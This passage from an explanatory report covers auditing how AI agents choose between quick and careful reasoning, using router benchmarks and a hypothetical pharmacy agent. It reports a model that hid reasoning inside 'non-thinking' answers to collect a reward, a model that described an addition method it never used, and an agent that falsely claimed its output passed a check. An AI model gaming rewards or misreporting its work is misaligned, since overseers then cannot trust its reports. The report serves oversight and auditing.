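Every figure from a sample needs a margin of error. For yes/no outcomes, Shihab and colleagues use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which contains every true rate reasonably compatible with the sample. At 95% confidence, its lower limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the one observed or higher. Its upper limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower.

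Suppose a procedure catches all ten dangerous requests in a sample. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 69%, the rate r at which r¹⁰ = 0.025. The true miss rate could therefore be as high as 31%, so the procedure might be no better than the quick rule. The interval works only for yes/no outcomes, so an auditor can apply it to miss rates but not directly to dollar losses.

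If the auditor finds the best fixed procedure and tests the selector on the same cases, the estimated gain from selection is too low on average, because the procedure with the highest score often benefited from luck on that sample. An ordinary confidence interval also assumes that the baseline was chosen in advance. Because it doesn't account for the chance that another sample would have produced a different winner, it can fail to contain the true gain more often than its confidence level suggests.

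Shihab and colleagues correct for this by calculating a separate, stricter interval for each model and for the perfect selector. The lower limit of the possible gain is the lowest plausible score of the perfect selector minus the highest plausible score of any single model. The auditor can instead choose the baseline on half of the cases and test on the other half. This often gives a narrower interval, but the result applies to the chosen baseline, which may not be the best one.

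They tested eight small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four standard question sets. All figures except those in the last column are in percentage points.

| | Best fixed model | Perfect selector | Possible gain | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval | Best router's gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 87.3 | 97.0 | 9.7 | 6.6–13.6 | 1.6–18.1 | 1.4 | 14.4% |
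| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 65.7 | 93.7 | 28.0 | 23.0–33.4 | 16.2–39.3 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 66.0 | 86.0 | 20.0 | 14.7–26.2 | 4.1–35.6 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 60.7 | 91.3 | 30.7 | 25.5–36.2 | 18.1–42.6 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

The corrected intervals are much wider, but all exclude zero, so the possible gain is real for these models. In an earlier trial with four models and 100 to 150 questions per set, the ordinary intervals excluded zero on all three sets, but the corrected intervals did so on only one.

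The routers' gains are less certain. Shihab and colleagues tested three routers and the eight fixed models together, correcting for having picked the best of eleven. On all four sets, the interval for the winner's advantage over the best fixed model began at zero. A router may still be useful, but the data don't establish that any of the three is better than always using one model.

A small net change in accuracy can also hide many corrected errors and many new ones. On the arithmetic questions, a method that ran every model and kept the most confident answer corrected 16 of the best model's errors but introduced 39 new ones. For an agent that can do harm, the auditor should list both the corrected and the new errors and look at what each would have caused, because one newly missed bleeding risk can outweigh many corrected false alarms.

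### What the large router comparisons found

Several studies in 2026 compared routers on the same models and questions. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which used the most models, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten routing methods with 33 models and 21 datasets. In the tests with leading models, the best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, and routing could match GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Other routers, including a commercial one, failed to match the best single model. The commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different set of models.

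For the smaller models in the benchmark, Shihab and colleagues report average scores of 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for a perfect selector. The best router achieved about 17% of the possible gain over the best single model. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have scored 73.1%. Li and colleagues infer that routers mostly learn broad differences, such as mathematics versus code. When no more than three of the 20 smaller models could answer a question, two of the leading routers picked one of them less than a quarter of the time.

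Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found a similar ceiling with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, but even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect selector. One of the best methods simply looks up similar past questions and uses whichever model did best on them. Training on about 13 times as many questions, with a larger text encoder that was also tuned for routing, added only 1.24 points on average.

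The leading routers had similar scores but made different choices on up to 70% of questions, and their wins and losses nearly cancelled out. Replacing one router with another of equal accuracy may therefore change which users get wrong answers. Questions that few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of the benchmarks but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and a perfect selector. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers more than the question, such as part of a model's attempted answer.

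Lee's results suggest that a written table can provide much of the benefit of a router. Counting only answers that were right in both runs, at least one other model correctly answered 29 questions that the best single model got wrong. Assigning one model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of them. Choosing separately for Korean, English and Hindi recovered two more, leaving six of the 294 questions for a more sophisticated router to improve. For the final table, Lee treated two models as tied if their accuracy ranking changed between the two runs, and chose the cheaper one. Using this table gave 262 correct answers for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 using the best single model.

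Lee built and tested the tables on the same questions, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The baseline was also unstable, since five different models came out as the best single model depending on how Lee scored the answers and which languages counted. An auditor should still compare any trained selector with a simple table like these, since a written rule is much easier to check and may perform just as well.

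These studies mostly concern choosing between different models, but an agent often chooses between a quick and a careful way of using one model, which may be easier. *VidRouteBench* includes cheaper and more expensive settings, and its router could predict fairly well which prompts a cheaper setting would be good enough for. The same method found almost no predictable differences among twelve closed models in another benchmark, where each model had a single setting.

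### A baseline chosen in hindsight

The baseline matters even more when new cases differ from old ones, as they often do in safety work. An operator has to use past cases to choose a fixed model. An evaluator who instead picks whichever model turned out safest on the test cases is comparing the selector with a choice that nobody could have made in advance.

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured the effect with 393 harmful requests and 44 models from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. It reserved whole categories of request for testing, so the router and one baseline could rely only on the other categories. The hindsight baseline was the model that did the least harm on the test requests. The table gives the share of requests that led to harmful output.

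| Models available | Router | Baseline chosen in hindsight | Baseline chosen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3% | 18.7% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 12.8% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 6.5% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 8.2% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

The router appears to increase harm at every size compared with the hindsight baseline, but it reduces harm slightly compared with the baseline an operator could have used. When all 44 models were available, at least one had a perfect record in each test group, so no router could have beaten the hindsight baseline.

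The distortion was much smaller when the test requests resembled the training requests. Hindsight improved the baseline by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points with a random split, and by 4.5 to 11.3 when whole categories were new. The same pattern appeared on AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The improvement was 0.3 to 0.4 points with a random split and 2.7 to 2.8 with new groups of tasks.

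A baseline chosen in hindsight can never do worse on the test cases than one chosen beforehand, so the direction of the error is certain, but its size is uncertain. With all 44 models, the advantage was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either of two AI judges labelled it harmful, but only 1.2 points under one judge alone. For pairs of models, removing the copyright requests reduced the extra distortion from new categories from 4.1 points to 1.1. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had fixed in advance. Choosing the baseline in hindsight also did no harm in LLMRouterBench's own data with all 20 smaller models, even when they held out whole datasets.

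The router is also unimpressive against the fairer baseline. It usually sent every new request to the same model, and the median difference from the baseline chosen beforehand was zero. Nearly all of its average advantage came from picking a better single model, so the results are weak evidence that it could match individual requests to models.

Tuning the router's settings on the test cases is the opposite mistake, and it favors the operator. When an evaluator did this, the router appeared to win with any number of models. The pharmacy's auditor can avoid both mistakes by finalizing the selector and the baseline on requests from January to June, then testing them on July's. A second test should hold out a whole group, such as every request involving a particular class of antibiotic.

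### Shuffling the selector's scores

A selector can reduce losses just by using the careful procedure more often, even if it sends the wrong cases there. To check for this, the auditor can shuffle the selector's scores among the requests and recalculate the loss. The selector then uses each procedure as often as before, but its choices are unrelated to the requests. Bhatti and Vaddina include such a control, which they call a signal-free router.

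In the pharmacy, shuffling the warning feature would send a random 5% of requests to deliberation. The computing bill would stay at $11,900, but the agent would miss about 63 dangerous requests instead of ten, and the monthly loss would rise from $60,400 to about $325,100. The large difference means that the feature separates dangerous requests from safe ones. The shuffled selector would still lose about $5,400 less than the quick rule, so a small gain over the quick rule wouldn't prove that a selector can tell dangerous requests from safe ones.

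The auditor can also shuffle the results a selector learns from and retrain the selector on them. In *VidRouteBench*, the router gained 0.188 with the real results and 0.010 with shuffled ones. The 0.010 is an estimate of how much the method would appear to gain if there were nothing to learn.

Each of these checks leaves a recognizable pattern when a selector fails it:

| Check | Pattern in the data | Likely explanation |
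|---|---|---|
| Repeat the runs | The best procedure for a request keeps changing, and the possible gain shrinks as the auditor adds runs | Much of the gain was luck |
| Correct the interval for the choice of baseline | The ordinary interval excludes zero but the corrected one includes it | The sample is too small to establish a gain |
| Choose the baseline beforehand | The selector loses to the hindsight baseline but matches or beats this one | The hindsight baseline relied on the test results |
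| Compare with a simple table | One fixed choice for each type of request does as well | The selector has learned only the types |
| Leave out whole groups of requests | Regret rises sharply, or nearly every request goes to one procedure | The selector's clues don't carry over to new groups |
| Shuffle the scores | The loss hardly changes | Any gain comes from how often the selector uses each procedure |

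## Inspecting a choice made inside the model

Rerunning past requests shows how much a selector's choices worsen results, but not what those choices depend on. If the selector is a written rule, an auditor can read it. When a language model decides for itself whether to reason about a prescription, there is no separate selector to read, so the auditor has to gather evidence about what produces the choice: the model's training, its settings and the text it has received.

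### How training teaches a model when to think

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward:

reward = log P(right answer, with the reasoning) − log P(right answer, without it) − γ × log(length of the reasoning)

P is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, length is in tokens, and γ, which the researchers set to 0.1, is the weight on length. The reward is high when a short piece of reasoning makes the right answer much more likely.

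For each training question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning. From those that led to a correct answer, the researchers kept the one with the highest reward and trained the model on it. They then repeated the process with more questions. They did this with three small models and compared the results with STaR, a similar method that selects reasoning only for correctness. Accuracy was about the same as with STaR, but the models wrote 20% to 27% fewer tokens.

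To find out whether the models had learned to adapt to the question or just to write less, the researchers called a question easy if one of the models could answer it correctly without reasoning. After training, Mistral 7B wrote 32 tokens on easy questions and 125 on hard ones, compared with 98 and 149 under STaR, so the reduction was larger on easy questions. The researchers did not test the method on agents.

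Like the router formula, this reward has no term for harm. Suppose that on a dangerous prescription, the model has a 70% chance of the right answer without reasoning. A 10-token note that leaves the chance at 70% gets a reward of −0.23. A 400-token analysis that raises it to 98% gets −0.26, so if both lead to the right answer, training favors the note. Yet the analysis reduces the expected loss by $1,400, according to the pharmacy's figures. If γ were 0.05, the analysis would get the higher reward, so the finished model's safety can depend on a number someone chose to control length.

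Later methods train the model to make an explicit choice between thinking and answering directly. In *AdaptThink* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues reward a correct answer with 1 point and add a small bonus, δ, for skipping the thinking. Training then favors skipping on a problem when

accuracy without thinking + δ > accuracy with thinking

The left side must also exceed the original model's accuracy. The original model always thought, so training on its own responses would never have rewarded skipping. The researchers therefore made the model skip thinking in half of the training responses. With δ at 0.05, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to skip thinking on 99.6% of grade-school mathematics problems but only 6.3% of problems from AIME, a difficult competition. Its responses became 40% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points.

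The results for a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, show how much depends on δ:

| Bonus for skipping (δ) | AIME problems answered without thinking | Accuracy on AIME | Average change in length, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 34.8% | −32.8% |
| 0.05 | 40.4% | 31.0% | −53.0% |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 26.7% | −64.5% |

If the pharmacy agent had been trained with δ at 0.05, it would reason deliberately about any request it could recognize as dangerous, since the quick rule's 70% accuracy on those requests plus 5 points is well below the 98% for deliberate reasoning. But if it could recognize only the warning feature, it would have to treat those 10,000 requests alike. The quick rule is right on 99.4% of them and deliberate reasoning on 99.96%. That gap is smaller than 5 points, so training would favor skipping deliberate reasoning on all of them.

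Models can also learn to get the bonus while still reasoning at length. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, tested a model trained with an earlier method called AutoThink. On AIME problems, its supposedly non-thinking responses averaged 10,845 tokens, nearly as many as the 11,976 in its thinking responses. The model had closed the thinking section immediately and then reasoned in the answer. A log that recorded only whether the thinking section was empty would have misclassified these responses as non-thinking.

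Gan and colleagues limit a non-thinking response to twice the average length of the final answers the model writes after thinking about the same problem. A non-thinking response over the limit loses 2 points. Within the limit, it earns 2 points if it is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. A thinking response earns 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. These rules kept disguised thinking below 10% of non-thinking responses on all five mathematics benchmarks and cut token use roughly in half.

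The same reward could be dangerous in a pharmacy. On a dangerous request, answering directly would earn 1.1 points on average (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1), while thinking would earn 0.98. Training would favor skipping the thinking even if the model could recognize the danger. An operator who adapts a model with such a method should therefore give the auditor the full reward, including the penalty for a wrong answer.

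A sensible reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns to choose well. *Ada-RS* (2026) describes attempts to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to think selectively when calling tools. After training on examples, the model thought in about half of cases, but at length. After training on pairs of better and worse responses, it thought every time. Filtering the training samples with a reward for efficiency made it think far less often without losing accuracy. *When2Think* (2026) uses the term "efficiency tax" for the accuracy that models lose on hard problems when they save computation.

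### How settings and instructions shift the choice

The operator of a commercial model usually can't change its training, but can influence how readily it thinks. In July 2026, Anthropic's guide for developers described the effort levels as follows:

| Effort level | Described behavior |
|---|---|
| Low | Minimizes thinking and skips it for simple tasks |
| Medium | Thinks moderately and may skip simple requests |
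| High (the default) | Almost always thinks |
| Extra high | Always thinks deeply |
| Max | Always thinks, with no limit on depth |

Each effort level sets a default, and the guide says that it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of thinking. The auditor should therefore check the logs for what the model did instead of relying on the level's description. At the lower levels, much depends on which requests the model treats as simple, and a repeat prescription for a familiar medicine may look as simple as any request the agent gets.

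Besides the system prompt, a phrase in a user message can shift the model's choice for one turn. Anthropic's examples are "Please think hard before responding" and "Answer directly without deliberating." Software around the model can add the first phrase to planning steps and the second to routine confirmations. The code that picks the phrase is then another selector, and the auditor has to check which steps it classifies as routine. A customer might also suppress thinking by asking for a fast answer.

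Anthropic warns that the exact wording of such instructions can matter and recommends testing them on a representative sample of requests. It considers the effort setting more dependable. However, changing the effort level during a conversation makes cached text unusable, which raises the cost, so Anthropic advises operators to keep one level per conversation and steer individual turns with phrases. An operator who follows this advice will rely on phrases, the less dependable control, when a routine conversation suddenly becomes serious.

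The agent's thinking and its answer share one limit on response length. A limit that suits short direct answers may cut the agent off while it reasons about a hard case. The response records when this happens, so the auditor can count these cases and look at what the agent did next.

### How well models judge what a task needs

Adaptive thinking works only if the model can tell which tasks are worth more effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick an effort level based on the task description before they started. The models' choices were not consistently better than random assignment in accuracy or cost.

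It worked better to start at the lowest level and retry at the highest if an external check failed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less than always using the highest level tested. Some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt, regardless of its level. The method also needs a reliable check, which the pharmacy doesn't have.

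Some evidence suggests that stronger models judge better how much thinking a task needs. *TuringSpace* (2026) compared ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Models that thought longer on average tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.75). Weaker models thought almost as long about easy puzzles as about hard ones, while stronger models concentrated their thinking on the hard ones. An auditor can make the same comparison with an operator's logs by dividing the average number of thinking tokens on the hardest quarter of tasks by the average on the easiest quarter. A safety audit should also compare dangerous requests with safe ones that look similar, because a dangerous request can be easy to answer once someone notices the danger.

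*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models can predict their own success better than chance, but reasoning models do no better at this than others. Models have particular trouble predicting difficulty when tasks are hard or unfamiliar. The survey also reports that a model can contain information about a task's difficulty and still fail to adjust its behavior.

A model's apparent self-knowledge may be a judgment about the wording of the question. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that models largely agree on which factual questions are hard, and that their ratings show no sign that they know their own particular strengths. On mathematics, reasoning models initially seemed to know what they could solve because they were working out the problems while stating their confidence. A model that has to choose before it starts working can't do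 this. The warfarin request reads like thousands of safe ones, so a model judging by appearance would probably class it as safe.

Models also misjudge how long they will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), Qwen3-8B estimated the duration of 68 tasks. It typically underestimated by a factor of 1.3 without thinking. With thinking, the factor rose to 1.7 because the model didn't allow for the time it spent thinking. This is another reason to measure response times instead of asking the model for an estimate.

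*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) proposes a method that tolerates some misjudgment. An agent estimates how much of a codebase a change will affect, makes the smallest edit that might work, and looks further only if a check fails. The main experiment tested hand-written policies, with no language model, on 121 simulated code edits. The proposed method completed every task at 85% lower cost than reading all the files first, and 16% lower cost than a more sensible alternative that read only files related to the search results.

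The estimates were wrong on all 18 tasks whose instructions sounded local but also required a change in another file. When Yin and Feng rephrased the instructions, the number of underestimated tasks rose to 40, including every task that involved a hidden file. The method still succeeded every time because the check caught each mistake. When Yin and Feng removed the last stage, in which the agent looks further after a failed check, success on the original tasks fell to 85.1%, and all the failures were on tasks with misleading instructions. These tasks resemble the warfarin request, except that the agent could use a test to detect that something was missing.

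Yin and Feng also ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on five edits to a real library, three times with each of three prompts. Even when instructed to read everything first, the model opened only one to four files on average. Their method used 4% fewer tokens than an ordinary agent prompt and succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, while the ordinary prompt succeeded in all 15. The large savings in the simulation are therefore weak evidence of what current agents would save, and the study doesn't establish how well those agents recognize simple tasks.

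### Giving the choice to a separate controller

An operator can also separate the choice from the work. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, tested a design in which one language model acts as the controller and assigns work to others. In each cycle, the controller goes through four stages:

1. It updates a short summary of what the work so far has established.
2. It lists possible next steps, without being told how much of the budget remains, so that it doesn't rule out expensive options too early.
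3. It weighs the options against the remaining budget and picks one.
4. It writes the instructions and chooses which earlier results each worker will see, or stops and submits an answer.

The comparison system, called direct control, used the same workers but chose each action in a single step after rereading the entire history. Both systems could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the task is to recreate a program from its documentation and behavior. Each cell gives the percentage scores with direct control and then with the separate controller.

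| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO ProofBench-Advanced) | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long reasoning problems (LongCoT-mini) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Recreating programs (ProgramBench) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The controller scored higher than direct control in all twelve comparisons, though several of the gains are small. It also used more of its allowance. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of its calls, while the controller used nearly all of them. Extra calls alone don't explain the gain there, because direct control stayed near 64% however large its allowance. At the smallest allowance, 400 calls, the controller did worse with Opus 4.8 (56.6% versus 62.7%) because deciding what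 to do used up calls that the workers needed. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether the separate stages, the short summary or the stored results helped most.

The controller was sometimes much better than the workers at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Dahal and colleagues measured how often a rating puts a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. On proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own answers scored 0.55 and the controller's verdicts scored 0.88. The difference was smaller with the other two models and almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on the long reasoning problems.

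This design is useful for audits mainly because it can leave a record of which options the controller considered, what it chose and what information each worker received. In the pharmacy, this record could show whether the controller ever considered checking for drug interactions. However, a language model still writes the controller's stated reasons, and they may not be the real reasons for its choice.

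### Whether the model used the procedure it reports

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described a method it hadn't used, the one taught in schools, where you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

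The model presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and separately learned its own way of adding. A pharmacy agent could likewise approve a request by reflex and, if asked, describe a thorough review of the patient's medicines. A model's later explanation is therefore weak evidence of the procedure it used.

Thinking text is better evidence because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach that answer. On a long calculation, the answer may depend heavily on the written steps. But when Anthropic first released visible thinking, it said in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that its results so far suggested models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention in their thinking. It concluded that monitoring the thinking of models at the time couldn't support strong arguments about their safety.

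Auditors should also verify an agent's reports of its own checks. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest tested effort reported that its output satisfied a numerical limit, but the external test showed that it didn't. The run at low effort passed. If an agent says it checked for interactions, the auditor should search the tool log for the lookup and repeat it.

The effort setting also doesn't reliably indicate which procedure the agent used. On programming tasks whose files included the project's history, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the existing fix in 15.9% of cases at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, so more effort often meant finding a solution instead of reasoning longer about the problem. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, turning reasoning off increased the average number of model calls from 5.4 to 21.5 and raised the cost to 4.58 times that of low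 effort. An agent that produces no thinking text may therefore still be doing a lot of work through its actions.

### Looking for search inside a network

Researchers can use neural networks that play games to study planning that isn't written out as text. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with its usual search switched off. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, they could predict its best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. Interfering with the activations for the squares of future moves also affected its chosen move unusually strongly. The network was looking ahead, but the results don't establish that it compared many lines of play as an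 ordinary chess program does.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network with 1.29 million parameters. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The researchers trained probes, which are simple models used to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

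A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations to test whether the agent's behavior changed to match. With the probe for the direction of boxes, it did 49% of the time. A probe for the agent's own direction also predicted fairly well, but changing the activations it read altered the agent's behavior only 7% of the time. An auditor who checked only how well the probes predicted would have missed this difference.

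The agent sometimes moved in circles before pushing a box. Its internal plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests it was using them to gain thinking time. To test this, the researchers trained a version that could stand still at a lower penalty than moving. This version spent the same total number of steps circling or standing still, but it stood still for more of them. Giving the original agent six extra steps to think at the start of a level also raised its success rate by 4.7%.

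In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers made a Sokoban agent of the same type wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 games. They read its plan after each round of internal computation and found that the plan improved in every layer of the network. So an agent can learn to gain thinking time through ordinary actions, without a thinking mode or any text. If a pharmacy agent opens the same record three times before approving a request, the repeated lookups could be wasted, or they could give it time to think, as circling does for the Sokoban agent. The auditor could test this by blocking the repeated lookups and measuring whether errors increase.

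Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't settle which procedure even this small network uses. They found no internal record of the values that a search would compare. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, would have to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network improves one plan instead of searching among several. The larger *AdaptThink* model has more than 5,000 times as many parameters, and its tasks are far less uniform than Sokoban levels.

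### What the auditor can do with each level of access

With access only to outputs and token counts, the auditor can test whether the choice to think responds to danger. For the pharmacy, the auditor could write 100 pairs of requests that differ only in the patient's new medicine, with co-trimoxazole in one and a moisturizer in the other. The medicine should appear in a tool result, as it would in normal use. If the model thinks about 60 requests in each group, the danger makes no difference to its choice. If it thinks about 95 of the dangerous requests and 10 of the others, its choice responds to danger, but it still skips thinking on 5% of the dangerous requests. Even if it thinks about all 100 dangerous requests, its true skipping rate could be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

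Access to thinking text lets the auditor see whether the model mentioned the antibiotic and what it concluded. With an open model, the auditor can also remove the step that mentions it, let the model continue from the edited text and see whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the step probably didn't determine it. But the dangerous requests that the model approved without thinking have no thinking text, so for those the auditor learns no more at this level of access than from outputs alone.

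Activations and token probabilities exist whether or not the model thinks. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) measures a model's confidence in its choice from the probabilities at the token where it starts or skips thinking. If the probability of skipping was 55%, the model could easily think the next time it gets the same request, whereas at 99% the choice was stable, though it may still have been wrong.

A probe could help explain a wrong choice. Suppose the auditor can read the interaction between the two medicines from the activations just before the model skips thinking, much as researchers have predicted refusals before any thinking starts. Then the model had the information but didn't act on it, so the operator should look at the training or the instructions. If the probe finds nothing, the record may not have reached the model, the model may need to think before it can connect the two medicines,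 or the probe may have been too simple to find the information.

| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and token counts | How often the model thinks about each kind of request, and which changes in a request affect this | Why it made a particular choice | Commercial models, over as many requests as the auditor can afford |
| Thinking text | What the model wrote before answering and, if the auditor can edit the text, whether a step affected the answer | Reasons it left out, or anything about requests it handled without thinking | Commercial models, though often only as summaries |
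| Activations and token probabilities | What information was present, how close the choice was and, after interventions, whether the model used the information | A complete account of the procedure | Whole plans in small game-playing networks, and short computations such as addition in a commercial model |

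## Finding the dangerous cases that received the cheap procedure

An auditor who knows what a selector responds to still has to find the cases in which its choice put someone at risk. Outcomes reveal few of these cases, so the auditor can search the records for the usual ways a dangerous case ends up with the cheap procedure, then write test cases for each way.

### Why averages hide these cases

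The pharmacy's selector should send all 10,000 monthly requests with the warning feature to deliberate reasoning. Suppose 1,000 of them, including 20 dangerous ones, go to the quick rule instead.

| | All 10,000 get deliberate reasoning | 1,000 get the quick rule |
|---|---|---|
| Misses with the feature, deliberate reasoning | 200 × 2% = 4.0 | 180 × 2% = 3.6 |
| Misses with the feature, quick rule | 0 | 20 × 30% = 6.0 |
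| Misses without the feature, quick rule | 19 × 30% = 5.7 | 19 × 30% = 5.7 |
| Total misses | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Misses as a share of all 200,000 requests | 0.005% | 0.008% |
| Computing bill | $11,900 | $10,910 |

Misses rise by more than half, which costs $28,000 a month, but accuracy over all requests falls only from 99.995% to 99.992%. The operator would notice the $990 saving first. Even a complete count of misses might not alert the operator. If misses occur at random around an average of 9.7, a selector that works as intended will have 15 or more in about 7% of months.

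The share of dangerous requests that got the quick rule is a more useful figure. It doubles, from 19 of 219 (9%) to 39 of 219 (18%). To estimate it, the auditor needs a pharmacist to identify the dangerous requests, regardless of which procedure handled them or whether anything went wrong.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in real data. The study used 300 software-repair tasks, rated by how much damage a wrong fix could do. The top group, which covers failures such as silent data corruption and security holes, contained 44 tasks. The researchers used the recorded results of 16 systems to calculate what would happen if a selector could send a quarter of the tasks to stronger systems. Picking that quarter by predicted consequence instead of at random would have raised the share of high-consequence tasks solved from 19.4% to 51.1%, while the share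 of all tasks solved would have barely changed, from 18.0% to 18.4%. A language model assigned the ratings, and nobody measured actual harm.

### Stakes mistaken for difficulty

Many selectors send easy cases to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, treats this as an established family of methods. This routing protects dangerous cases only if they also tend to be hard. He et al. found almost no correlation between a task's difficulty and its consequence, with values from −0.11 to +0.05 depending on who or what rated the consequence.

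In their data, sending the hardest tasks to the stronger systems was worse than choosing tasks at random. When the quarter of tasks with the lowest success rates went to the stronger systems, only 6.8% of the high-consequence tasks succeeded, because even those systems failed at many of the hardest tasks. Choosing tasks by the difficulty predicted from their descriptions raised this to 29.0%, still far below the 51.1% achieved by choosing them by predicted consequence.

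Models that decide for themselves how long to think didn't make up for this. The correlation between thinking length and consequence was 0.00 for Qwen3-8B, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.24 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought 21% longer about high-consequence tasks than about low-consequence ones, and o4-mini thought 31% longer. All three models date from 2025, so an auditor should repeat the measurement on the model in use.

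*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes risk as a policy decision about which consequences of failure are acceptable, not an estimate of difficulty. A selector can still learn to apply such a policy. In a study by He and colleagues, a small model rated each task from its description alone. It put 39 of the 44 high-consequence tasks in the top group and the other five in the middle one, but fewer than half of the tasks it put in the top group belonged there. It did worse outside software, recognizing six of ten high-consequence finance questions and none of three in mathematics.

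Commercial routers have had this problem since they were introduced. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three open-source routers and two commercial ones from Amazon. Their tests included very simple arithmetic problems and a set of 50 harmful requests, in plain and adversarial forms. The table gives the share that each router sent to the stronger of its two models.

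| Router | Simple arithmetic | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (open source) | 100% | 4% |
| BERT classifier (open source) | 98% | 8% |
| Language-model classifier (open source) | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon, choosing between Meta models | 70% | 69% |
| Amazon, choosing between Anthropic models | 64% | 10% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

Four of the five routers sent most of the harmful requests to the weaker model. In one pairing, Mistral-7B, the weaker model, complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all the plain ones. The open-source routers had learned from people's or GPT-4's preferences between answers, and Kassem and colleagues conclude that these routers mostly reacted to a request's topic. The models are outdated and 50 requests are a small sample, but the test is easy to repeat on a current router.

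The auditor can look for this problem in the records by listing, for each kind of request, the operator's figure for the loss from a miss and the share of requests that got careful handling. If that share varies with topic or length but not with the loss, stakes probably don't affect the choice of procedure. If a router scores stakes and complexity separately, as InfoQ reports Cloudflare's does, the auditor can also search any stored scores for high-stakes, low-complexity requests that went to a cheap model.

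### A short reply that approves a large plan

An agent often proposes a plan and waits for approval. A reply such as "Yes, go ahead" looks trivial, but it may authorize a long series of actions. Xue and colleagues note that even routers designed for safety checks assess each input independently, so they would miss the connection between the reply and the plan.

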